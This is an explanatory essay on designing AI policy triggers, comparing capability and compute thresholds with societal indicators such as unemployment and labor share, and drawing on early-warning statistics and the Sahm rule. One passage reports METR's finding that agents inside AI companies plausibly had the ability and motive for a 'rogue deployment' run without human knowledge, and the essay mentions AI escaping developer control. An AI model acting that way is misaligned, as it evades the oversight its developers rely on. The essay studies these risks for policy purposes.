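# Societal Indicators as Triggers for AI Policy

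## What a policy trigger is and what it can watch

A policy trigger is a rule that a government or company writes in advance to tie an action to a number. When the number crosses a set value, the action follows, or at least someone has to decide whether it should. Bank regulators and health ministries have used such rules for years. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known triggers now in force are based on the technology, either the computing power used to train a model or what the model can do in tests. Triggers could instead be based on the condition of society. A government might act when unemployment rises, when labor share (the part of national or business income that workers receive as wages and benefits) falls, or when a country's score on a democracy index drops. It might also act on the state of the information environment, meaning the sources, platforms and habits through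 which people learn about public affairs.

### The parts of a trigger

For example, suppose a town draws all its water from one reservoir. The water company publishes the reservoir's level every Monday, and its drought plan bans the use of garden hoses once the level falls below 40 percent of capacity.

The water level is the indicator, a repeatedly published number that stands for a condition people care about, here the risk that the taps will run dry. Forty percent is the threshold. The plan may also contain an attribution test, which checks how much of the change came from the cause that the action addresses. If the level fell because a water main burst, the remedy is to repair the main, and a hose ban would do little to help.

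The next part of a trigger is the decision-maker. Under an automatic trigger, the ban begins if Monday's figure is 39 percent, without anyone deciding that day. Under guided discretion, the company's board looks at the figure and the weather forecast and may decline to act, but it must explain why. The action is the ban. The last part is the condition for ending it, such as four weeks in a row above 55 percent. The threshold for ending the ban is well above the 40 percent that starts it because a ban that ended at 41 percent would start and stop whenever it rained.

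A trigger doesn't need an attribution test, but it does need an action, because otherwise the reservoir level is only a statistic. It also needs an ending condition, or the ban becomes a permanent rule. Even a complete trigger can err by firing when no shortage is coming (a false alarm) or by not firing before the taps fail (a missed alarm).

### Capability triggers in force today

A capability trigger is a policy trigger whose indicator is what an AI model can do or the computing power used to train it. A societal trigger's indicator is a condition of society, such as the unemployment rate. AI companies' safety frameworks and a handful of laws already use capability triggers.

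A company framework is a public promise to put certain safeguards in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI uses two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the ability to open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI may not deploy a High model (put it into use) until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, so the framework is closer to guided discretion than to an automatic trigger.

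A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. The company cited the Astra results and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI did not conclude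 that Astra met the Critical threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out" weeks before it was ready to write "meets", so in practice the threshold for acting was lower than the one in the definition. The pause on Astra work also had a condition for ending, since each piece of work could resume once it met the new security standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, and that threshold contains an attribution test. One way to meet it is for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. "Double" means two years of progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times the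 computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would then bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Numbers of this kind have to be interpreted, and that can be difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had become hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. An outside reviewer can also reach a different conclusion. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined the company's August risk report with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's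 early warning threshold. Choosing who interprets the numbers is therefore as much a part of designing a trigger as setting the threshold.

The action that a capability threshold triggers has changed over time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. That argument applies to any trigger that binds a single company, whatever the indicator.

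Lawmakers have chosen a cruder measure, computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models". *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the law defines these as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer falls under the law as soon as it starts such a training run, before anyone can know what the finished model will be able to do. Computing power is a useful stand-in for capability because a developer can count it in advance.

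Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. Revenue indicates a company's size and its means to comply, not capability or the condition of society. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors raised the figure from $100 million while narrowing the bill to meet objections, so it did not come from a risk calculation alone. Each year the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions, which is sensible because computing power grows quickly.

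New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in effect from January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the changes, including the same $500 million revenue threshold and a cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

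Crossing these legal thresholds does not stop or slow anything. In California it mainly triggers disclosure duties, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents this disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

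### From capability to social effect

Several steps separate what a model can do from its effects on a country. For example, a model may be able to settle insurance claims as accurately as a trained clerk. That is a capability, and at first only the developer knows about it. The model is deployed when the developer sells access to it, and used when insurers process real claims with it. The social effect begins when insurers hire fewer clerks. If enough firms in enough trades do the same, the unemployment rate or labor share changes.

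Any step in this chain can fail. The developer may hold the model back. Insurers may not buy it, because their software is old or their lawyers are worried. If they do buy it, they may keep all their clerks and settle more claims. Or the clerks may leave and find other work, so the change in their occupation doesn't show up in the national rate.

| Link in the chain | What one could measure | Kind of trigger |
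|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training compute; results on tests of hacking or research skill | Capability trigger |
| Deployment | Which models are on sale, to whom, and with what limits | Neither kind in the strict sense |
| Use | Share of firms using AI; how much they rely on it | Neither kind in the strict sense |
| Social effect | Unemployment, labor share, democracy scores | Societal trigger |

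The two middle rows are less empty than they look. Anthropic titles the first column of its own table "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model that already has that capacity could cross the threshold without improving, because an organization gave it more to do.

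Some harms can also occur before a model is released. A model with strong hacking skills can do damage inside the laboratory, which is why OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development. Employment statistics would give no advance warning of such damage.

When a reading moves depends largely on its position on the chain. A leading indicator moves before the harm, and a lagging indicator moves with it or after it. In the drought example, March snow on the hills is a leading indicator of a summer shortage, and the number of households with dry taps is a lagging one. For job losses from AI, a capability test leads, possibly by years, and the share of firms using AI leads by less. The unemployment rate lags because it counts people who have already lost work or failed to find it.

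Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the harm. Unemployment lags job losses but can lead mortgage defaults, so a trigger meant to prevent defaults could reasonably use it. But the earlier an indicator falls in the chain of events leading to a harm, the more chances remain for the harm not to occur.

A decision-maker can try to gain time by acting on a forecast of the indicator, as Anthropic did with its research threshold. In a securities filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model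 and the other the direction of the company's research. A government could similarly act on next year's projected unemployment rate, but it would then have to defend the projection as well as the threshold.

### Supporting people, slowing deployment, halting development

Public debate often runs together three quite different things that a government might do once a trigger fires.

A triggered policy can support the people whom the change has harmed, with longer unemployment benefits, retraining or direct payments. This support addresses harm after it has occurred and doesn't change the technology. It also requires little evidence about the cause, because a claims clerk who has lost a job needs to pay the rent whether the cause was an AI model or a recession.

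Slowing deployment delays the use of capabilities that AI systems already have. A government might stagger the release of new systems, require a waiting period before firms use them in certain work, or cap how quickly use may spread. Knowing the cause of the layoffs matters a great deal here, because if high interest rates caused them, holding back AI will not bring the jobs back, and the public loses whatever good the systems would have done in the meantime.

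Halting development stops the training of more capable models, which is the first step in the chain. It is the most drastic of the three, but it addresses harms already under way only indirectly. For example, insurers could keep replacing clerks with the models they already have.

News coverage of a single announcement can easily blur the difference between action on deployment and action on development. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the pace of AI. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which is an action on deployment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training, which is an action on development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next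 model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, put the delay at six weeks. A company can do both at once, but a law would have to specify which of them it covered.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing AI development but not stopping it. He considers a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Slowing development is also different from slowing the spread of finished systems through the economy. Someone could consistently want laboratories to keep working at full speed while hospitals, courts and insurers adopt the results more gradually.

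No societal indicator triggers any of these company measures. Anthropic confines its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. Even a steep rise in unemployment would not by itself cross any of the capability thresholds above.

Support is the easiest of the three actions to tie to a societal indicator, because it is useful even if AI is not the cause. Halting development is the hardest, because an unemployment figure reflects the effects of systems already in use and is little guide to the dangers of the next one. Whether a societal indicator can justify slowing deployment is contested. Slowing deployment targets the step at which a model reaches workers and voters, but it also withholds a useful technology because of a number that may arrive late and may have changed for reasons other than AI.

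## Reasons to watch society, and reasons to watch models

The main reason to act on societal indicators is that AI may do harm that no test of a model would reveal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even though no AI system rebels and each one does roughly what its owner asked.

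### How well-behaved systems could do harm together

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why markets and governments serve people tolerably well. The first is that people deliberately steer these systems when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The second, which they consider more important, is that the systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Companies need workers, who spend their wages, so other companies make what workers want. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

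Employers and armies have a practical reason to look after people because they need them, and AI could remove that reason. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI that can do almost any mental work would leave far fewer tasks to move to, and employers and armies could then function without most people. People would also be less able to steer these institutions deliberately, because a strike does little to an employer who can replace the strikers.

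Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as a precedent. Their governments live on oil or similar income, so they depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to the public. There are exceptions, most obviously Norway, although it was already a democracy when it found oil. AI might make governments even less dependent on their citizens than oil does, because an oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

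This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. If AI makes faster and better decisions, a company that insists on human approval for each one will lose business to a company that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. One part of society also can't easily fix the problems in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with monthly payments. The payments replace the lost income, but citizens now depend on the government for money, and the government no longer needs their taxes. Companies that have grown rich from AI can also spend some of their money lobbying for rules that suit them.

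In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible, so they count it as an existential catastrophe.

Testing models one at a time would not reveal harms that depend on how widely models are adopted. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims clerks with a model that settles claims accurately and politely. An evaluator who checks the model for hacking skill or deceit would correctly find nothing wrong. The harm depends on how many employers, courts and ministries also replace staff with models.

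The argument is a series of plausible steps rather than a measured trend, and two of the steps are open to doubt. AI would have to replace people in nearly all their roles, not just many of them, and voters would have to fail to protect themselves while they still could. On the point about voters, Kulveit and colleagues reply that any limit on AI's role gives up something valuable, so companies will look for ways around it, and a country that holds back may fall behind those that don't. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

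A trigger that slows deployment is one of these limits, so by their reasoning it would delay the problem without solving it. Their argument also favors adopting the rule early. The government that must respond to the trigger is one of the institutions that may come to need people less, so the rule has a better chance of protecting citizens if it is adopted while the government still depends on them.

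### Measuring human influence

Ordinary economic statistics could look healthy for most of this process. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that tracked average pay would see it rise until shortly before the collapse. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, could grow throughout.

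Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators of human influence itself. Some of the raw material for them exists, but most of the indicators don't.

| Proposed indicator | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital | Labor share | A category for AI in the national accounts |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without supervision | Surveys of whether firms use AI | A count of who or what makes the decisions |
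| Human-made share of widely consumed culture | Occasional estimates for samples of online content | A regular series and a reliable way to tell the difference |
| Complexity of legislation | The full text of laws, which anyone can analyze | An agreed measure of whether people can understand them |

Measuring AI's share of GDP requires deciding who produced what. A model has no income of its own, so when a law firm pays a developer for a model that reviews contracts, the national accounts record the money as somebody's wages or profits. A statistician would have to decide how much of the firm's output to credit to the model and how much to the lawyer who checks its work.

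AI's role in corporate decisions is even harder to measure. A manager who approves every recommendation from an AI system is formally in charge, and only someone inside the company could know whether the manager exercises any judgment. If regulators tied a penalty to that measure, companies would have a strong incentive to keep a human signature on each decision.

The complexity of legislation is the closest to being usable today. A researcher can count the words and cross-references in a country's laws and extend the count back for decades. Kulveit and colleagues suggest complexity as a proxy for whether people can still understand the law. But legislators wrote long, complex statutes well before AI, so a rising count would not show that AI was responsible.

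Two of the questions that Kulveit and colleagues leave to future research matter a great deal for triggers: how to tell AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie. Without an answer to the second, a government would have indicators but no principled way to set thresholds. For now, it would have to rely on cruder published statistics, such as labor share.

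### Why capability is a poor guide to timing

Another argument for watching society applies even if one doesn't believe in disempowerment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on capability.

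In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must then go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. A test of how well a model designs molecules would therefore be a poor guide to when patients will benefit. One would have to look at the trials, and at whether regulators had found a way to make them faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that where safety matters, the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that did far worse in hospitals than its developer's tests had suggested. A capability score can therefore mislead about the size of an effect as well as its timing.

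Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode the constraints on AI, while Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to remain a real constraint and, if reformed, a source of stability. If institutions keep AI's spread slow, a government has time to see an indicator move and respond. If competition removes those constraints, the same indicator may move only after much of the change has happened. Societal triggers are therefore most practical if Kapoor and colleagues are right, though the harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear is the stronger reason to want them.

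Kapoor and colleagues prioritize institutional reform and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when it comes, rather than slower deployment. They grant that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they criticize people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and cite resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. A government that followed their advice would watch societal indicators closely and, when one changed, would be more likely to retrain workers or rewrite a licensing rule than to hold back a model.

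Their argument also applies best to organizations that have something to lose. A hospital has to answer to regulators, lawyers and patients before it changes how it works, while a criminal group that wants to break into the hospital's computers has no such constraints.

### Harms that give no warning

Some of the worst harms would not move any societal indicator in advance. Suppose a model can guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. The day before that person releases it, unemployment, labor share and the country's democracy score all look as they did the month before. Health authorities can count infections only once the virus is spreading. A large cyberattack is similar, although a rise in smaller attacks might give some warning. Kulveit and colleagues name cyberattacks and new bioweapons as the standard examples of deliberate misuse, the kind of danger that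 led researchers to develop tests of dangerous capabilities.

Societal indicators would also miss dangers that arise inside AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without humans knowing. METR could study this because it had access to the models and to information about how the companies used them, which the companies provided.

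One practical advantage of watching models is that, before release, the developer knows where the model is and can run the same test on it many times. If the result is bad, the developer can add safeguards or withhold the model. Nobody can try a change on a country first to see the result.

The early test is more valuable when the harm is irreversible. A government cannot recall a virus, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot collect the copies. Waiting for a societal indicator makes sense only if the damage it records can still be repaired, as when a government can restore unemployment benefits that it cut too soon.

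Slow harms are not always repairable, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite a hypothesis from Kasirzadeh in which small AI-related harms accumulate and weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. If so, a societal indicator might change slowly for years and then be useless once the collapse begins. A trigger for such a harm would need a threshold low enough to be crossed during the slow change, so it would produce more false alarms.

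### The judgment inside a capability threshold

Supporters of capability triggers can fairly claim that tests give earlier warning than societal statistics, but it is harder to claim that tests are more objective. For example, Anthropic relied on expected progress, which is a matter of judgment, when it declared in November 2026 that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met.

The dispute over the evidence had begun months earlier. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to the sample size and question framing of a survey on how staff used the models. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and the company's own monitoring for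 signs of acceleration. Anthropic had already reworded the threshold in April, after readers pointed out that its language could be clearer.

By August, the question was whether an acceleration just below a factor of two should count as a factor of two. The public version of Anthropic's next risk report put the acceleration below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

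METR then spent more than eleven weeks inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. Attribution, usually considered the weak point of societal triggers, is also difficult inside a single company whose staff can answer questions.

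Outsiders could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, and it will apply to almost any detailed evidence about how a company speeds up its research. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The redactions also covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its decision five days later.

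Cotra (2026) read the public version and concluded on November 6, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

Cotra also shows how much depends on the choice of indicator. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, doubling the pace means a combined 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency must grow 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year. That means algorithmic progress speeding up threefold, and Cotra's own estimate is a factor of two to three.

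Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of progress in algorithms rises with the square root of each. To go two to three times faster without extra computing power, a company would need the equivalent of four to nine times as much research labor. Cotra raises this to about ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. The same year at Anthropic could therefore count as a twofold speed-up in capabilities or a tenfold speed-up in research labor, so a policy has to specify which it means. Anthropic's policy specifies capabilities.

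Even the capability figure may be misleading. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on the index while open-ended research remains much less automated.

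None of this makes Anthropic's decision to act on expectations unreasonable. As Zinner points out, benchmark results also lag behind research, because the work that produced a better model is over by the time anyone can test it. In its October securities filing, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Acting on forecasts avoids this delay but makes the decision harder for outsiders to verify.

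If a government used the unemployment rate as a trigger, economists anywhere could dispute the figure, because it comes from a public agency that explains its methods and does not sell AI models. They would have much more trouble agreeing on whether AI had changed the rate.

### Matching the trigger to the harm

The two kinds of trigger complement each other. Capability triggers suit harms that come quickly or cannot be undone, such as engineered pandemics, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their developer's control. They also suit the automation of AI research, since it begins inside AI companies. In all these cases, testing a model before release is more useful, even if the test is imperfect, than collecting accurate statistics afterward.

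Societal triggers suit harms that depend on how many people and organizations use AI, and what they use it for. Job losses and a falling labor share are examples, because no test of a model can show how many clerks insurers will lay off. Gradual disempowerment is another, but a government would have to act well before the loss of human power became obvious.

Damage to the information environment is a reason to watch both society and models. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing how well models can sway people's emotions, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies, and a developer could run these tests before release. But the tests don't measure how widely a model is used, and a mediocre model that supplies half the country's news could change far more minds than a very persuasive one that hardly anyone uses.

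A government could also use tests of models to decide which social indicators to track. If tests showed that a new model handled insurance claims as well as a trained clerk, the statistical office would have good reason to start publishing monthly figures on the hiring of claims clerks while most of them still had their jobs. The test result alone would be weak grounds for restricting the model.

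## Thresholds, false alarms and delay

Suppose the statistical office starts publishing how many claims clerks insurers hire each month. The normal figure is about 1,000, but it might be 940 in March and 1,070 in April because one large company held its recruiting drive later than usual. A government that wants to know when AI is reducing hiring has to pick a threshold below 1,000. If it picks 950, it will act several times a year in response to ordinary variation. If it picks 600, it will almost never make that mistake, but insurers could go a long time without replacing clerks who leave before anyone responds.

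### Misses and false alarms

Central banks have the same problem with financial crises, and their researchers have a standard way to analyze it. *‘Real Time’ Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (Alessi and Detken, 2009) tested whether 89 indicators could warn of costly booms, meaning booms in share and property prices that end in a serious slowdown. The data covered 18 countries between 1970 and 2007. For each quarter, the paper recorded whether an indicator was above its threshold and whether a costly boom began within the next six quarters.

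An indicator has two error rates. The miss rate, M, is the share of periods with impending harm in which the indicator gives no signal. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of periods without impending harm in which it gives one. If harm was coming in 10 quarters and the indicator gave no signal in 2 of them, M is 0.2. If no harm was coming in 100 quarters and the indicator gave a signal in 10 of them, F is 0.1.

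Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of harms caught, 1 − M, against F for every possible threshold. At an extremely strict threshold, the indicator never fires, so it catches no harms and causes no false alarms. At an extremely loose one, it always fires, so it catches every harm and causes a false alarm in every quiet period. An indicator with no predictive value traces a straight line between these two points, since it can catch 30 percent of harms only by also firing in 30 percent of quiet periods. A good indicator's curve lies above that line because it catches more harms at the same false alarm rate. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the curve, but only a better indicator can improve the curve itself.

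### Weighing one error against the other

To choose a point, a government has to decide how much it minds each error. Alessi and Detken combine the two rates into a single loss:

L = wM + (1 − w)F

Here w is the weight on misses, between 0 and 1. The loss alone doesn't show whether an indicator is worth having, because the government could also ignore it. If it never acts, it misses every harm and has no false alarms, so its loss is w. If it always acts, it misses nothing but every quiet period is a false alarm, so its loss is 1 − w. The usefulness of an indicator is how far it improves on the better of these two:

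U = min(w, 1 − w) − L

Take an indicator with M = 0.2 and F = 0.1. A government that weights the two rates equally has a loss of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the usefulness is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. A government that sets w at 0.8 has a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. Always acting would give it a loss of 0.2, so the usefulness is only 0.02. The indicator is equally accurate in both cases, but a government this worried about misses would do almost as well by always acting.

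It could also lower the threshold. The table gives invented error rates for three thresholds on the same indicator, with the resulting usefulness at three values of w. A negative number means the government would do better to ignore the indicator and either always act or never act.

| Threshold | M | F | U at w = 0.2 | U at w = 0.5 | U at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
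| Middle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.12 |

No threshold is best for everyone, and how much weight to give false alarms and misses depends on the action. A false alarm that extends unemployment benefits costs some public money, while a miss leaves people without income. A false alarm that slows deployment withholds a useful technology from everyone. A government could therefore reasonably use two thresholds for the same indicator, a looser one for support and a stricter one for slowing deployment.

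Alessi and Detken think that central bankers usually give misses less weight than false alarms, partly for political reasons. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the crash by cutting interest rates. A bank that ends a boom because of a false alarm will face public anger. Even a bank that acts correctly may be criticized for acting too harshly, because nobody can observe the crash it prevented. Officials who slowed AI deployment in time would have the same difficulty defending themselves.

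### When most alarms are false

If a harm is rare, most alarms will be false even with a false-alarm rate of only 10 percent. Suppose a harm occurs in 5 percent of years and the indicator catches 80 percent of cases. Over 1,000 years, it would catch 40 of the 50 harmful years and raise false alarms in 95 of the other 950, so about 70 percent of its alarms would be false.

| | Harm coming | No harm coming | Total |
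|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are true, or about 30 percent, yet the indicator has the same M and F as the one that scored 0.35 above. An indicator can score well even when most of its alarms are false because w applies to error rates, not individual mistakes. With w at 0.5, missing all 50 harms is as bad as 950 false alarms, so one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. A government that thought a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm should ignore this indicator, because its mistakes would add up to 2 × 10 + 95 = 115, against 2 × 50 = 100 for never acting.

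Researchers disagree about whether to build the rarity of the harm into the formula. Sarlin proposed a loss function that does so in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*. In a 2014 comment on that paper, Alessi and Detken replied that this makes the results too sensitive to small changes in the weight, and recommended keeping the simpler version. Either formula can work if officials understand what the weight means. The larger difficulty for AI is that nobody knows how rare the harm is.

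A government can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second reading before it acts. If the two readings are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance of catching a harm both times is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Over 1,000 years, that gives 32 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about 77 percent of alarms are true. But the government now misses 36 percent of harms instead of 20 percent, and it acts one period later on the ones it catches. Even ignoring the delay, usefulness at equal weights falls from 0.35 to about 0.32. With these numbers, waiting is better only for a government with w below 0.36.

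Readings are rarely independent. A statistical office uses the same survey and method each time, so a flaw that distorts one figure will often distort the next. An outside event, such as a long strike, can also affect both readings. Suppose that half of all false alarms repeat in the next reading, and that 90 percent of true alarms do. The government would then see 36 true alarms and 47.5 false ones, so only 43 percent of the alarms would be true. A second indicator from a different source usually helps more than a second reading of the first.

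### The Sahm rule

The best-known trigger based on unemployment comes from Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve. Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed that the government automatically send people money early in a recession. Payments would begin when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months was at least 0.50 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. In April 2008, the average was 5.0 percent, up from a low of 4.5 percent a year earlier, so the rule would have triggered payments.

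Averaging three months smooths out some of the random variation. Sahm used a rise rather than a fixed level because the unemployment rate of a healthy economy changes over time. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates of that rate range from 6.2 percent in 1978 to 4.6 percent in 2019.

The rule has a very good record on past US data. On average, it would have fired within three months of the start of the six recessions before 2019. Sahm found only one false alarm since the Second World War, in 1959, and a recession followed six months later. But this record is partly a result of choosing the threshold to fit the same data. Michaillat and Saez (2024) explain in *Has the Recession Started?* that 0.5 is the lowest value that produces no false alarms between 1960 and 2022.

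Michaillat and Saez find that the rule breaks down before 1960. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) gives an example from 1934, when the reading peaked at 3.98 points without a recession, and also finds the rule performs poorly in Japan. Michaillat has since written that rules of this type work well in other countries too, so Japan may be an exception. A government would still need to test any borrowed threshold on its own data.

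The rule's first big test after its publication and the pandemic came on August 2, 2024, when new jobs figures were released. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* rose from 0.43 in June to 0.53 in July. Four days before the release, *Wall Street is worrying about the ‘Sahm Rule,’ which predicts recessions* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Sahm was cautioning investors against using the rule to forecast a recession prematurely. On the day of the release, Sahm told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, that "this time really could be different".

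The indicator crossed the threshold in July only because the official unemployment rate is rounded to one decimal place. Michaillat and Saez calculate that the unrounded figures gave 0.49 that month, just below the threshold of 0.5. The unrounded reading rose to 0.54 in August. Employ America, a policy research group, objected that people had become fixated on whether the number was above or below 0.5, as though only a reading below it were safe.

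No recession followed, but the labor market was weakening. In *A Year With No Jobs*, an essay in the newsletter stayathomemacro written just before the January 2026 jobs report, Sahm expected revised figures to show that job growth had started to weaken in the summer of 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already made a preliminary estimate that its count for March 2025 was 911,000 jobs too high. So although the 2024 signal was a false alarm about a recession, it arguably reflected a real slowdown in hiring. A government that had designed the trigger to help people who couldn't find work would have had good reason to act.

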